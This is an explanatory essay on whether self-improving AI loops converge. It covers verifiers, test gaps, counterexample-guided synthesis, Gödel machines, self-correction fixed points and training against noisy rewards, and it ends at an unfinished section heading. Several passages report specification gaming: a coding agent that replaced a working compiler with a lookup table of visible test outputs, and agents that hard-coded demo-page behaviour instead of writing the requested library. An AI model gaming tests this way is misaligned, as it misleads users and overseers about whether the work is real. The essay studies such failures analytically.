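# Do loops of generating, testing and improving settle down? Convergence and stability in self-improving systems

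## What the loop is, and what it means for it to settle

A self-improving loop is a procedure in which an AI system produces something, tests it, and uses the result to produce something better. Engineers run such loops to write software, search for algorithms and train language models. One pass through the three steps is a round. A candidate is anything the loop proposes in a round, such as an answer, a program or a new version of a model. The specification is the full statement of what people want from the candidate. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores the candidate, and can be a set of tests, a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person.

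### One round, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that reads dates written as year-month-day. The specification is to return the date if it exists in the calendar and report an error otherwise. The verifier is a set of five tests.

The model's first draft splits the text at the hyphens and returns the three numbers without checking them. It passes three tests and fails two, both on dates that do not exist. The model receives the failure messages and adds a table of month lengths (31 days for January, 28 for February and so on), so that the code rejects any date that doesn't fit the table. The new version passes all five tests, and the loop stops.

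| Input | Correct behaviour | First draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-03-15 | accept | accepts | accepts |
| 1999-12-31 | accept | accepts | accepts |
| 2000-01-01 | accept | accepts | accepts |
| 2021-13-01 | reject | accepts (fails test) | rejects |
| 2021-04-31 | reject | accepts (fails test) | rejects |
| 2024-02-29 (no test) | accept | accepts | rejects, wrongly |

The last row shows an error that the tests miss. 2024 was a leap year, so 29 February was a valid date. The first draft accepted it only because it accepted everything, and the revision that raised the score from three to five made the code reject it. Further rounds won't fix this, since no test fails and the model has nothing to respond to. Even adding a sixth test for that date might only lead the model to treat every fourth year as a leap year. That rule is wrong for 1900, because century years are leap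 years only when they are divisible by 400.

The example is invented, but this kind of fault is common. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had models write small functions from short plain-language requests. One task was a days-in-month function whose listed requirements included the leap-year rule. On the eight core tasks, 30 of 48 first drafts were faulty. Typically, the draft handled the common case but didn't check for bad input.

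### What a loop can change

Loops differ in what they change. The date loop changes one piece of work, as does Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model drafts, criticises its draft and revises it. Loops such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change a population of programs. Others, such as STaR, change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the reasoning that reached correct answers, trains on it and repeats. Loops such as the Darwin Gödel Machine change the agent's own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed.

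These loops differ a good deal in what remains after they end. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that refined outputs vanish when the episode ends, while changes to weights or harness accumulate. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that alter a system's state from methods that only spend more computation on the case at hand. A mistaken habit in the weights therefore carries into the next round, whereas a leap-year bug in one function stays in that function.

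### Four meanings of "convergence"

If x_n is the candidate after n rounds and F is everything that happens in a round, then x_{n+1} = F(x_n). A language model's output is usually partly random, in which case F gives a probability distribution over next candidates instead of a single candidate. People who report that a loop "converged" may mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a loop settles when its score stops rising. This is a plateau, and the date loop reaches one at five out of five. The candidates may still be changing, because a loop left running could forever rewrite the parser into different versions that all pass.

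A stronger claim is that the candidates stop changing. A candidate x is a fixed point if F(x) = x, but it need not be a finished program. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two small models to repeatedly find and fix bugs in the same program, with no tests and no memory of earlier versions. Some loops reached a fixed point because the model reported no bugs. Others did so because the model replaced a passage with an identical one, or tried to replace a passage that was not in the file, which left the program unchanged.

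In the third meaning, which comes from the study of dynamical systems, a loop has settled if it returns to the same place after a disturbance. That place is called an attractor, and the states from which the loop ends up there form its basin. The date parser loop is stable in this sense, even though the program it returns to is wrong. If someone deletes the month table from the revised parser, two tests fail again, and the model will probably restore the table with the same leap-year bug.

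This kind of stability is hard to measure, partly because runs diverge even when nothing disturbs them. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a small OpenAI model its own output for thirty steps, inserted foreign text partway, and sorted the end states into clusters. With 400 tokens inserted (roughly 300 words), about 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin, but random sampling made two undisturbed twins differ about 35% of the time. When the loop kept its full history, about half the runs at that dose had left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. That fell to about 36% when the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, so some of the apparent recovery happens because the loop loses earlier text.

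The fourth meaning, the one users care about, is that the end state meets the specification. None of the other three implies it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the score had stopped rising because it was at its maximum, yet the specification was far from met. Coding agents built a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language. One result passed 100% of the tests available during the work and 35% of the tests the researchers had kept back.

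### Oscillation, drift and collapse

Loops can also fail to settle, or settle while getting worse. A loop oscillates when it keeps returning to earlier candidates in a cycle. Some of the bug-fixing loops that Wang-Lin and colleagues ran alternated indefinitely between a correct program and an incorrect one, so the quality of the result depended on which round came last. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar behaviour in text, where repeated paraphrasing settles into versions that recur with a fixed period. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that the same model's outputs could converge on a stable meaning, cycle or diverge, depending on the prompt.

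Drift is a gradual movement of true quality away from the measured score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that drift can occur even when the verifier computes its score without error. Suppose a program has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly, and scores zero. Each update lets the program solve one more task within the limit but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. The program does not cheat. The score misses the loss because it never counted the slow solutions.

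Collapse is a lasting fall in true quality or in variety. The familiar example is a model that repeatedly trains on its own output and loses the rare cases. But variety can also shrink without training or testing. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional random mutation method showed nothing comparable. A loss of variety among candidates is therefore poor evidence that a verifier steered them, because the model's own biases can have the same effect.

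### Tests are a sample of the specification

Text in year-month-day form has eight digits, so there are a hundred million possible inputs. The specification covers all of them, but the tests check only five. Real test suites have often been sparse too. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, then a standard benchmark, which averaged fewer than ten tests per problem. When they increased the number of tests 80-fold, pass rates across 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

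Those lost passes were false positives, which are wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. The leap-year parser is another false positive. A false negative is a correct candidate that the verifier rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) contains a simple, deliberately planted example.

The task in *SpecGuard* concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, handles dates in web traffic. The written specification is 192 lines long and covers three date formats, leap years and two-digit years. One of the seven accompanying test cases expects 38 seconds where the right answer is 37, so every correct parser fails it.

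Other cases are open to dispute. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, discuss a Django bug report about a date-picking widget that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which is not mentioned in the report. A programmer could instead have the widget return whatever the user typed, as it does for other impossible dates. That would fix the crash but fail the test, and Aggarwal and Hu count this as a fault in the test. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an agent making what appears to be the same repair and faults the patch, because it passes on a pseudo-date that the form will then try to parse. Whether the rejection is a false negative depends on how much one takes the specification to imply, so any count of false negatives is uncertain too.

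A verifier can wrongly approve an update or wrongly reject one, and these two errors trade off against each other. Moser and colleagues call a verifier sound if it approves only improvements and complete if it approves all of them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Because the tests are a sample, it matters which ones the loop has used. The loop uses results from visible tests to improve, while held-out tests are kept outside the loop and only measure the result. In the SQL task, visible tests checked each feature separately, and held-out tests combined features in one query, as the specification required. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and it was 65 percentage points in the case above. A gap of zero would not prove the database correct, since the held-out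 tests are also a finite sample.

### Overfitting and gaming

A system overfits to its tests when it improves on the tests used for selection but not on new ones. This can happen without any exploit. In the SQL database, separate pieces of code handled joining tables, grouping rows, and so on, and each passed its own test. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that joined two tables and grouped the result by a joined column failed.

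Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well in a way that the specification's author did not intend. Zhao and colleagues found a blatant case in an agent asked to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

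Both failures appear in the measurements as a gap. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap", which I think is

 a misleading name: when they read the generated programs, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that failed to work together or missed edge cases were much more common. Plain inability enters the number as well. On several tasks the gap barely moved when the researchers made combined-feature tests visible, which suggests that the agents could not build the combinations even with the right feedback. To separate these causes someone has to read the code or the agent's record of its work.

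Definitions add to the difficulty. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. Read literally, this includes the SQL database, as well as a result that Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) place outside both categories in *Building to the Test*. They asked agents for a reusable software library and checked its behaviour by running 222 tests on a demonstration page. Several agents passed 221 or 222 of the tests by writing the behaviour straight into the page, leaving the library unused or missing. In one such run, the researchers replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. More tests of behaviour would not have caught the problem, because the page behaved correctly and the tests did not cover the request for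 a library.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a real loop satisfies them. A proof that drift is possible also doesn't show how often drift occurs. Proofs about individual programs have a similar limit. *SWE-Proof* calls the agent's proof in the date-widget repair "a faithful proof of an insufficient claim". A proof checker accepted it, but the agent had described only two outcomes, date accepted or date rejected, and the required behaviour had three.

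Controlled experiments can identify causes. Haeri and Ghelichi kept the number of tests and the test-writing model fixed, and varied whether the model received the full list of requirements. Its tests caught all 30 faulty drafts when it had the list, and 18 when it was instead told to cover edge cases. This advantage appeared on small functions with unstated requirements but disappeared on a public benchmark of mostly algorithmic problems.

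Records of real use are large and realistic, but a correlation in them can have several explanations. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to flag tests that demand unstated details, and flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The gap could be due to unfair tests or harder tasks. To help separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and regraded the failed repairs, and 61% then passed, compared with 29% when they forced the same loosening on unflagged tasks. Such checks need public data, which is scarce for the most advanced loops. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders know the leading laboratories' practices only through what those laboratories choose to publish.

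## Proofs for loops whose test is never wrong

The date parser with the leap-year bug stayed wrong because none of its five tests covered 29 February. Suppose the verifier could check a program against the calendar on all hundred million inputs and return any input on which the program fails. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about loops with such a verifier. Some theorems guarantee that the loop reaches a correct program, while others guarantee only that it eventually stops improving.

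### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a program, and an exact checker either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program fails. Each new proposal must handle all the counterexamples found so far correctly. The checker is usually a logical solver that reasons about all inputs at once, though *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) also allows black-box checkers, which the solver can query but not inspect.

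Suppose the learner has four candidate rules for leap years and the checker has the real calendar. The table shows whether a year is a leap year under each rule.

| Candidate rule | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never | no (wrong) | no | no (wrong) |
| B: divisible by 4 | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| C: divisible by 4 but not by 100 | yes | no | no (wrong) |
| D: as C, plus years divisible by 400 | yes | no | yes |

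The learner proposes A, and the checker returns 2024. That rules out only A, so the learner tries B and receives 1900, then tries C and receives 2000. Only D is left, and the checker accepts it in round four. If the checker had answered the first proposal with 2000, that would have ruled out both A and C, and the loop would have finished in three rounds.

The same reasoning covers any finite set. Suppose there are N candidates and at least one is correct. A rejected candidate fails on its own counterexample, so the learner can never propose it again. The checker makes no mistakes, so a correct candidate passes every counterexample and remains available. Each failed round therefore removes at least one wrong candidate. At most N − 1 candidates are wrong, so the loop succeeds by round N. If no candidate is correct, the learner runs out of candidates after at most N rounds, which shows that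 the set contains no solution.

On its own, a language model that revises code doesn't meet the condition on the learner, because it may fix the latest failure and bring back an old one, as some of Wang-Lin and colleagues' bug-fixing loops did. A harness can enforce the condition by rerunning all stored counterexamples and discarding any draft that fails one, but the model may then never produce a draft that passes them all.

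The bound of N rounds is also of little use when N is large and each counterexample removes only the candidate just tested. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons*, give an example with four candidate systems, which differ in two settings with two options each. The specification limits the chance of reaching a bad state to 30%. An ordinary counterexample to the first candidate is a path to that state that involves both settings, so it rules out only that combination. But the first candidate's option for the first setting makes the chance at least 60%, whatever the second setting is. A checker that computes this minimum can reject two candidates at once. With improvements of this kind, a search through 3.1 million versions of a network protocol took minutes instead of a day.

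In the leap-year example, 1900 and 2000 together rule out all three wrong rules, and no single year does. Jha and Seshia (2015) prove in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that solving such problems with the fewest queries is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large cases. They also relate the number of examples to the teaching dimension, which is the number a helpful teacher needs in the worst case to single out one candidate from the set. It can be as high as N − 1, in which case even the best-chosen examples must eliminate wrong candidates one by one. A learner that happens to propose the correct program early finishes sooner, because the loop stops when the checker approves a program.

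The counting argument fails when there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose the correct rule is to accept every year, and the candidates are that rule and all rules of the form "accept years up to k". A learner that always proposes the smallest k consistent with its counterexamples will propose 1, receive year 2 as a counterexample, propose 2, receive year 3, and continue forever, even though the correct rule is a candidate. Testing the candidates in a numbered order would eventually find the correct rule if the checker always returned a result. But the time this takes depends on the rule's position in the list, which nobody knows beforehand, and no checker can decide every question about every program.

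### Which counterexamples, and how much memory

Jha and Seshia study how a loop can learn an infinite set when the checker reports only one kind of error. Behaviours are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the target is the set of allowed ones. The learner receives a stream that eventually lists every allowed behaviour. The checker's counterexamples are behaviours that the learner's candidate allows and the target forbids. The loop converges if, from some round on, it always outputs the correct set, even if nobody can tell when that round has arrived.

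Jha and Seshia prove that a loop can learn the same targets whether it receives the smallest counterexample or an arbitrary one, even though engineers find short failing cases easier to debug. A learner that receives counterexample 50 can ask about the smaller numbers one at a time and find the smallest counterexample itself. That takes extra queries, so the choice may still affect speed, which the theorem doesn't address.

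Restricting the checker to counterexamples below a fixed bound makes the loop weaker. The example in the paper's proof doesn't establish this, because a learner could identify those targets from the allowed behaviours alone, but another example does. Suppose the target is either all numbers or the numbers from 0 up to some limit. With unrestricted counterexamples, the learner first proposes all numbers. If it receives a counterexample, there is a limit, and the learner only has to track the largest number in the stream. But a checker restricted to counterexamples below 1,000 returns nothing when the limit is 1,000 or more, so the learner cannot distinguish a distant limit from no limit. Tests that use only small inputs likewise miss errors that occur only on large ones.

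If the checker returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest allowed behaviour seen so far, the effect depends on the learner's memory. Engineers in industry impose a similar limit when they simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run. For a learner with unlimited memory, the restriction makes some targets unlearnable and adds no new ones. For a learner that can store only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information, Jha and Seshia find that the restriction makes some targets unlearnable but others learnable. Such a learner can ask about numbers it already knows are forbidden, and it learns how large the earlier examples were from where the counterexamples stop. It can then query everything below that point to recover what it had forgotten.

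### Search that keeps its best candidate

Evolutionary search, the family to which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve belong, makes partly random changes to candidates and favours those that score well. It needs only a score, not counterexamples. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) gives a standard convergence theorem that a search finds the optimum with probability one, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, if it never discards its best candidate and can reach every candidate. A search that can discard its best candidate may reach the optimum and then lose it, since nothing marks that candidate as the best possible.

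For a finite set, the proof is short. Suppose that, wherever the search currently stands, it has at least a probability δ > 0 of jumping to an optimum in the next round. The probability of missing every optimum for t rounds in a row is then at most (1 − δ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (2025) states this as a probability of success by round t, 1 − (1 − δ)^t.

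But δ can be tiny. *Drift Analysis with Fitness Levels for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2023) describes the simplest such algorithm, in which a candidate is a string of n zeros and ones. Each round flips every bit independently with probability 1/n and keeps the better of the old and new strings. Suppose n is 10 and the score rises with the number of zeros, except that the string of ten ones scores highest. Once the search has reached ten zeros, only flipping all ten bits at once can improve the score. The chance of that in any round is 1 in 10^10, so the improvement takes ten billion rounds on average. Trying each of the 1,024 possible strings once would have found the optimum.

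Other scoring rules lead the search to the optimum much faster, but the general theorem does not distinguish fast rules from slow ones. The theorem's second condition is also doubtful when a language model makes the changes, given the repetition that Gurkan and colleagues found. Many systems also exclude the least likely words when they sample from a model, which can make some programs impossible to reach.

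*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a language model that works with a formal verifier, a tool that proves properties of programs. The work has four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding facts that hold on every pass through the program's own loops, and completing the proof with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model repeats a stage until it succeeds. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts when δ is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.1.

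They report that more than 90,000 trials agree with the formula. The trials were simulations that drew successes and failures from the probabilities the formula assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about language models. The result depends mainly on the assumption that δ stays constant. If a model instead gradually uses up its good ideas, so that attempt t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², every attempt still has some chance of success, but the probability of failing forever is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals one half.

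### Why a score with a maximum must level off

A different kind of theorem needs no assumption about how the loop finds its improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider a quality score V between 0 and 1 and suppose that round t raises its expected value by at least η_t, a positive amount. Adding up the rounds gives an expected quality after T rounds of at least V(z₀) + η₁ + … + η_T, where z₀ is the first draft. Quality cannot exceed 1, so

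η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀).

The total gain cannot exceed the gap between the first draft's score and the maximum. If the first draft scores 0.7 out of 1, at most six rounds can gain 0.05 each. The theorem doesn't fix the order of the gains, so a loop could improve by almost nothing for a hundred rounds and then gain 0.2 in one. The theorem requires that no round lowers the score on average, because a loop that alternately gained and lost 0.05 could continue forever without settling.

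Any percentage score must therefore plateau if the loop keeps improving, whatever the system behind it is like. Suppose an agent halves its failure rate every round:

| Round | Score | Gain in percentage points | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | 3.3 |
| 1 | 85% | 15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 92.5% | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 96.25% | 3.75 | 26.7 |

Both columns describe the same agent, but its score shows sharply diminishing returns while the number of tasks it completes between failures doubles each time. A plateau in the score is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped growing, particularly near 100%. A score that flattens at 70% still has room to rise, but the theorem doesn't explain why the loop stopped there.

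### Whether the ceiling can move

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this result to coding agents whose model weights stay frozen. An agent can reach a certain set of edits with its present prompts, tools and tests. If quality over that set has a ceiling, the agent's quality levels off at or below it. But an agent that rewrites its own harness may enlarge the set, and so raise the ceiling without retraining. In their example, an agent is stuck on a test that fails at random. It writes a small script to isolate the problem, and in later rounds it can check repairs that it couldn't check before. Auditors who look only for changes to the weights would miss this kind of change.

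The argument assumes that changing the harness can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay fixed, but that the weights still impose a final ceiling that no harness the model could build would exceed. Together, these assumptions imply that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling, but not a steady approach to it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra with the proof assistant Lean and point out that nobody has measured either assumption.

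The assumption about the harness is plausible, because an agent that can run tests can confirm repairs it would otherwise have to guess at. It is less clear what counts as enlarging the set. If the agent could have written its script in the first round, then the script and everything it makes possible were already within reach, given enough rounds. On that view, the set never grew and the agent just took time to explore it. The paper acknowledges that it has no principled way to distinguish enlarging the set from exploring it.

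The paper proposes an experiment but does not carry it out. Researchers would hold the model fixed, add tools in steps, and measure the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If that share rose with better tools, it would support the assumption. The paper's data, from runs on SWE-bench tasks and logs of development sessions, show revision levelling off but do not identify the cause.

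The effect of assuming a final ceiling depends on how quality is measured. A score from 0 to 1 has a ceiling by definition, and that ceiling may be 1, so the assumption excludes nothing. On an open-ended measure, the assumption could be false. For example, a frozen model might write a program that searches exhaustively for better programs, and the result would then depend on computing power as much as on the weights. The assumption also fails if the harness can retrain the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data, as an example.

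The other half of their theorem concerns runaway improvement. If every round improves quality by at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling. This cannot happen on a percentage score, because a loop that starts 0.3 below the maximum and gains 0.05 per round would have to exceed the maximum in round seven. Enlarging the reachable set can lift such a score from one plateau to a higher one, but the score must still level off. On an open-ended measure, quality may never level off even if the reachable set is fixed, since an infinite set can contain better and better programs with no upper limit on quality. The proof requires a ceiling on quality, and the reachable set matters only if it determines that ceiling.

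Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also prove that choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the highest ceiling among them and no higher. They define a ceiling as the best quality attainable on any task, so the result doesn't hold for average scores. If one agent solves the first five of ten tasks and another solves the last five, each scores 50% alone, but an exact checker that selects the correct answer on each task scores 100%.

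### The Gödel machine

A loop can also require a proof before it accepts any change to itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime.

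The proof searcher generates proposed rewrites of the program together with proofs about them. When it finds a proof that switching to a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine switches. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that, in a certain sense, such a machine does not miss a larger improvement by taking the first small one. It switches to a new program only after proving that switching has higher utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search. The utility of continuing already includes any better rewrites the searcher would find later.

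This guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms contradict one another, the proofs are worthless, and if the axioms misdescribe the environment, the proofs may not hold in the real one. If the utility function counts passed visible tests, the machine would accept a lookup table like the one in the C compiler run, provided it could prove that the table scores higher. In Schmidhuber's harmless example of the same logic, the environment gives the most reward for repeatedly pressing a lever, and a short proof can show that the machine should abandon its lengthy set-up work and press the lever.

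The machine may also miss some real improvements. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms of this kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may be statements that a rewrite would help. In Moser and colleagues' terms, the verifier is sound but incomplete. A machine that never finds a suitable proof keeps its original program permanently, which is a fixed point and consistent with the theorem.

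Some of the required proofs may be easy. To justify making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, the machine only has to prove that the benefit exceeds the small loss from the rewrite, without calculating either exactly. Finding proofs in general may be much harder. Schmidhuber's initial searcher takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof-finding method would take, but the constant is one divided by the probability that the searcher initially assigns to that method. If the method has 20 instructions, each equally likely to be any of the 50 in the language, the constant is 50^20, or about 10^34.

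Better automated provers could shorten the search, but they would still need axioms to start from. Nobody has a formal description of next month's bug reports, so an agent that repairs software can't prove that a new prompt will help. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites on coding tasks instead of proving that they are improvements.

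## Proofs for loops whose test makes mistakes

An agent that tests its changes instead of proving them will sometimes keep a bad change and discard a good one. The counting argument for exact checkers then no longer works, because the loop can discard a correct candidate or stop at a wrong one. We can still prove where such a loop ends up if we make one assumption about how often the verifier errs and another that its error rates stay the same from round to round. Real loops are more likely to break the second assumption.

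### A model that corrects its own answers

In the simplest case, a language model answers a set of questions and then repeatedly revises its answers, using only its own judgment to check them. It may spoil a right answer or fail to fix a wrong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after another round. The critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

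If a is the share of right answers now, the share after the next round is

a_next = CL·a + CS·(1 − a).

Suppose CL is 0.95, CS is 0.20, and the model has 60 of 100 answers right. It keeps 57 of those 60 and repairs 8 of the other 40, which makes 65. Accuracy stops changing when a_next equals a, which happens at

a* = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Here that is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. At that level, the model gets four of its 80 right answers wrong each round and corrects four of its 20 wrong ones, so the score stays at 80% even though eight answers change every round.

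The distance to a* shrinks by the factor CL − CS each round, which is 0.75 in this example. A model that starts below 80% improves, and one that starts above it gets worse:

| Round | Start at 60% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Yang and colleagues call a* an upper bound, but this is true only if the model starts below it. The formula also allows oscillation. A model that always reverses its answer to a yes-or-no question has a CL of 0 and a CS of 1, so if its accuracy starts at 60%, it alternates between 40% and 60% forever.

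Real models have very different values of CL and CS. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both for eleven models by asking each question a second time. The table shows four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column applies the formula to the paper's measurements.

| Model | First answers right | Right after one correction | CL | CS | Fixed point a* |
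|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired almost a quarter of its wrong answers but still lost accuracy, because only about six of every 100 answers were wrong to begin with. It repaired 1.5 of those and spoiled 3 of the other 94. The fixed point is also sensitive to small errors in CL when CL is near 1. If Qwen2.5-7B spoiled 1.2% of its right answers instead of 0.6%, its fixed point would fall from 96% to 92%.

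The prompt changes both numbers, usually in opposite directions. Telling Llama3-8B to look for mistakes raised its CS on GSM8K from 44.9% to 47.9% but lowered its CL from 91.7% to 77.7%. This lowers the fixed point from 84% to 68%, which is below the accuracy of the model's first answers. The 2025 paper reports a similar decline on the same benchmark when the prompt was "Are you sure?"

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round and used them to predict five rounds. They used eight models and eight benchmarks, though not every pairing, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones. They also forced Llama3-8B to start from accuracies between 0% and 100%, and every run approached the same final value.

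The weak point is the assumption that CL and CS stay constant. They are averages over questions, so they can change as the mix of right and wrong answers changes, even if the chances for each question are fixed. Suppose that on half the questions, the easy ones, the model never spoils a right answer and repairs 40% of wrong ones. On the other half, the hard ones, it spoils 10% of right answers and repairs no wrong ones. If the model starts with half of each group right, then CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20, as before, and the formula gives a final accuracy of 80%. But accuracy approaches 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises to about 63% by round four and then falls towards 50%.

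The experiment with forced starts could not reveal this problem, since these questions would also end at 50% from any start. In a more relevant check, Yang and colleagues tracked CL and CS for Llama3-8B over several rounds and found both nearly constant. Five rounds would also have exposed an example as extreme as this one, where the formula predicts 73% and the true figure is 63%. A milder mixture could go unnoticed and still end at a different value from the one the formula predicts.

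If an exact verifier protects every right answer, CL is 1 and the formula becomes

a_t = 1 − (1 − CS)^t · (1 − a₀).

With a CS of 0.20, a model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches about 96% after ten rounds and approaches 100%. The researchers simulated this by using the answer key to freeze each answer once it was right, and accuracy rose well above the level reached by ordinary self-correction. But the model can reach 100% only if it has some chance of correcting every wrong answer. It would never solve the hard questions in the example above unless it got them right at the start.

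### Training against random errors

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so a verifier's error on one problem also affects later answers to other problems. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ, and adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether verifier errors only slow learning or can reverse it.

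The answer depends on one number, J, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose half the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. The average reward is 0.55. Right answers earn 0.9 on average, which is 0.35 above that, and wrong answers earn 0.2, which is 0.35 below. Training therefore favours right answers despite the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier instead accepted 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J would be −0.1 and training would favour wrong answers.

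For the general case, let p be the share of wrong answers. The average reward is the true-positive rate minus J·p. A right answer therefore scores J·p above average, and a wrong one J·(1 − p) below. The gap between them is J, or J/σ after dividing by the standard deviation σ.

Rad and colleagues then treat the model as if a single adjustable number z set p, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training rule moves z by an amount proportional to −p(1 − p)·J/σ, and each small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

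dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so J alone sets the direction. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the share has no tendency to move either way. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Even a perfect verifier cannot improve a model that never produces a right answer, because training has no right answer to reinforce. In the equation, p is then exactly 1, and the right-hand side is zero whatever J is. When there are several right ways to solve a problem, a fuller version of the equation shows that the one most common at the start crowds out the others, even with a perfect verifier.

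Many training runs add a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Rad and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, p settles at a single stable value. If J is above zero, that value lies between zero and the reference model's share of wrong answers, and it moves towards that share as J falls to zero. With the penalty, verifier noise therefore affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

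### The experiments with injected noise

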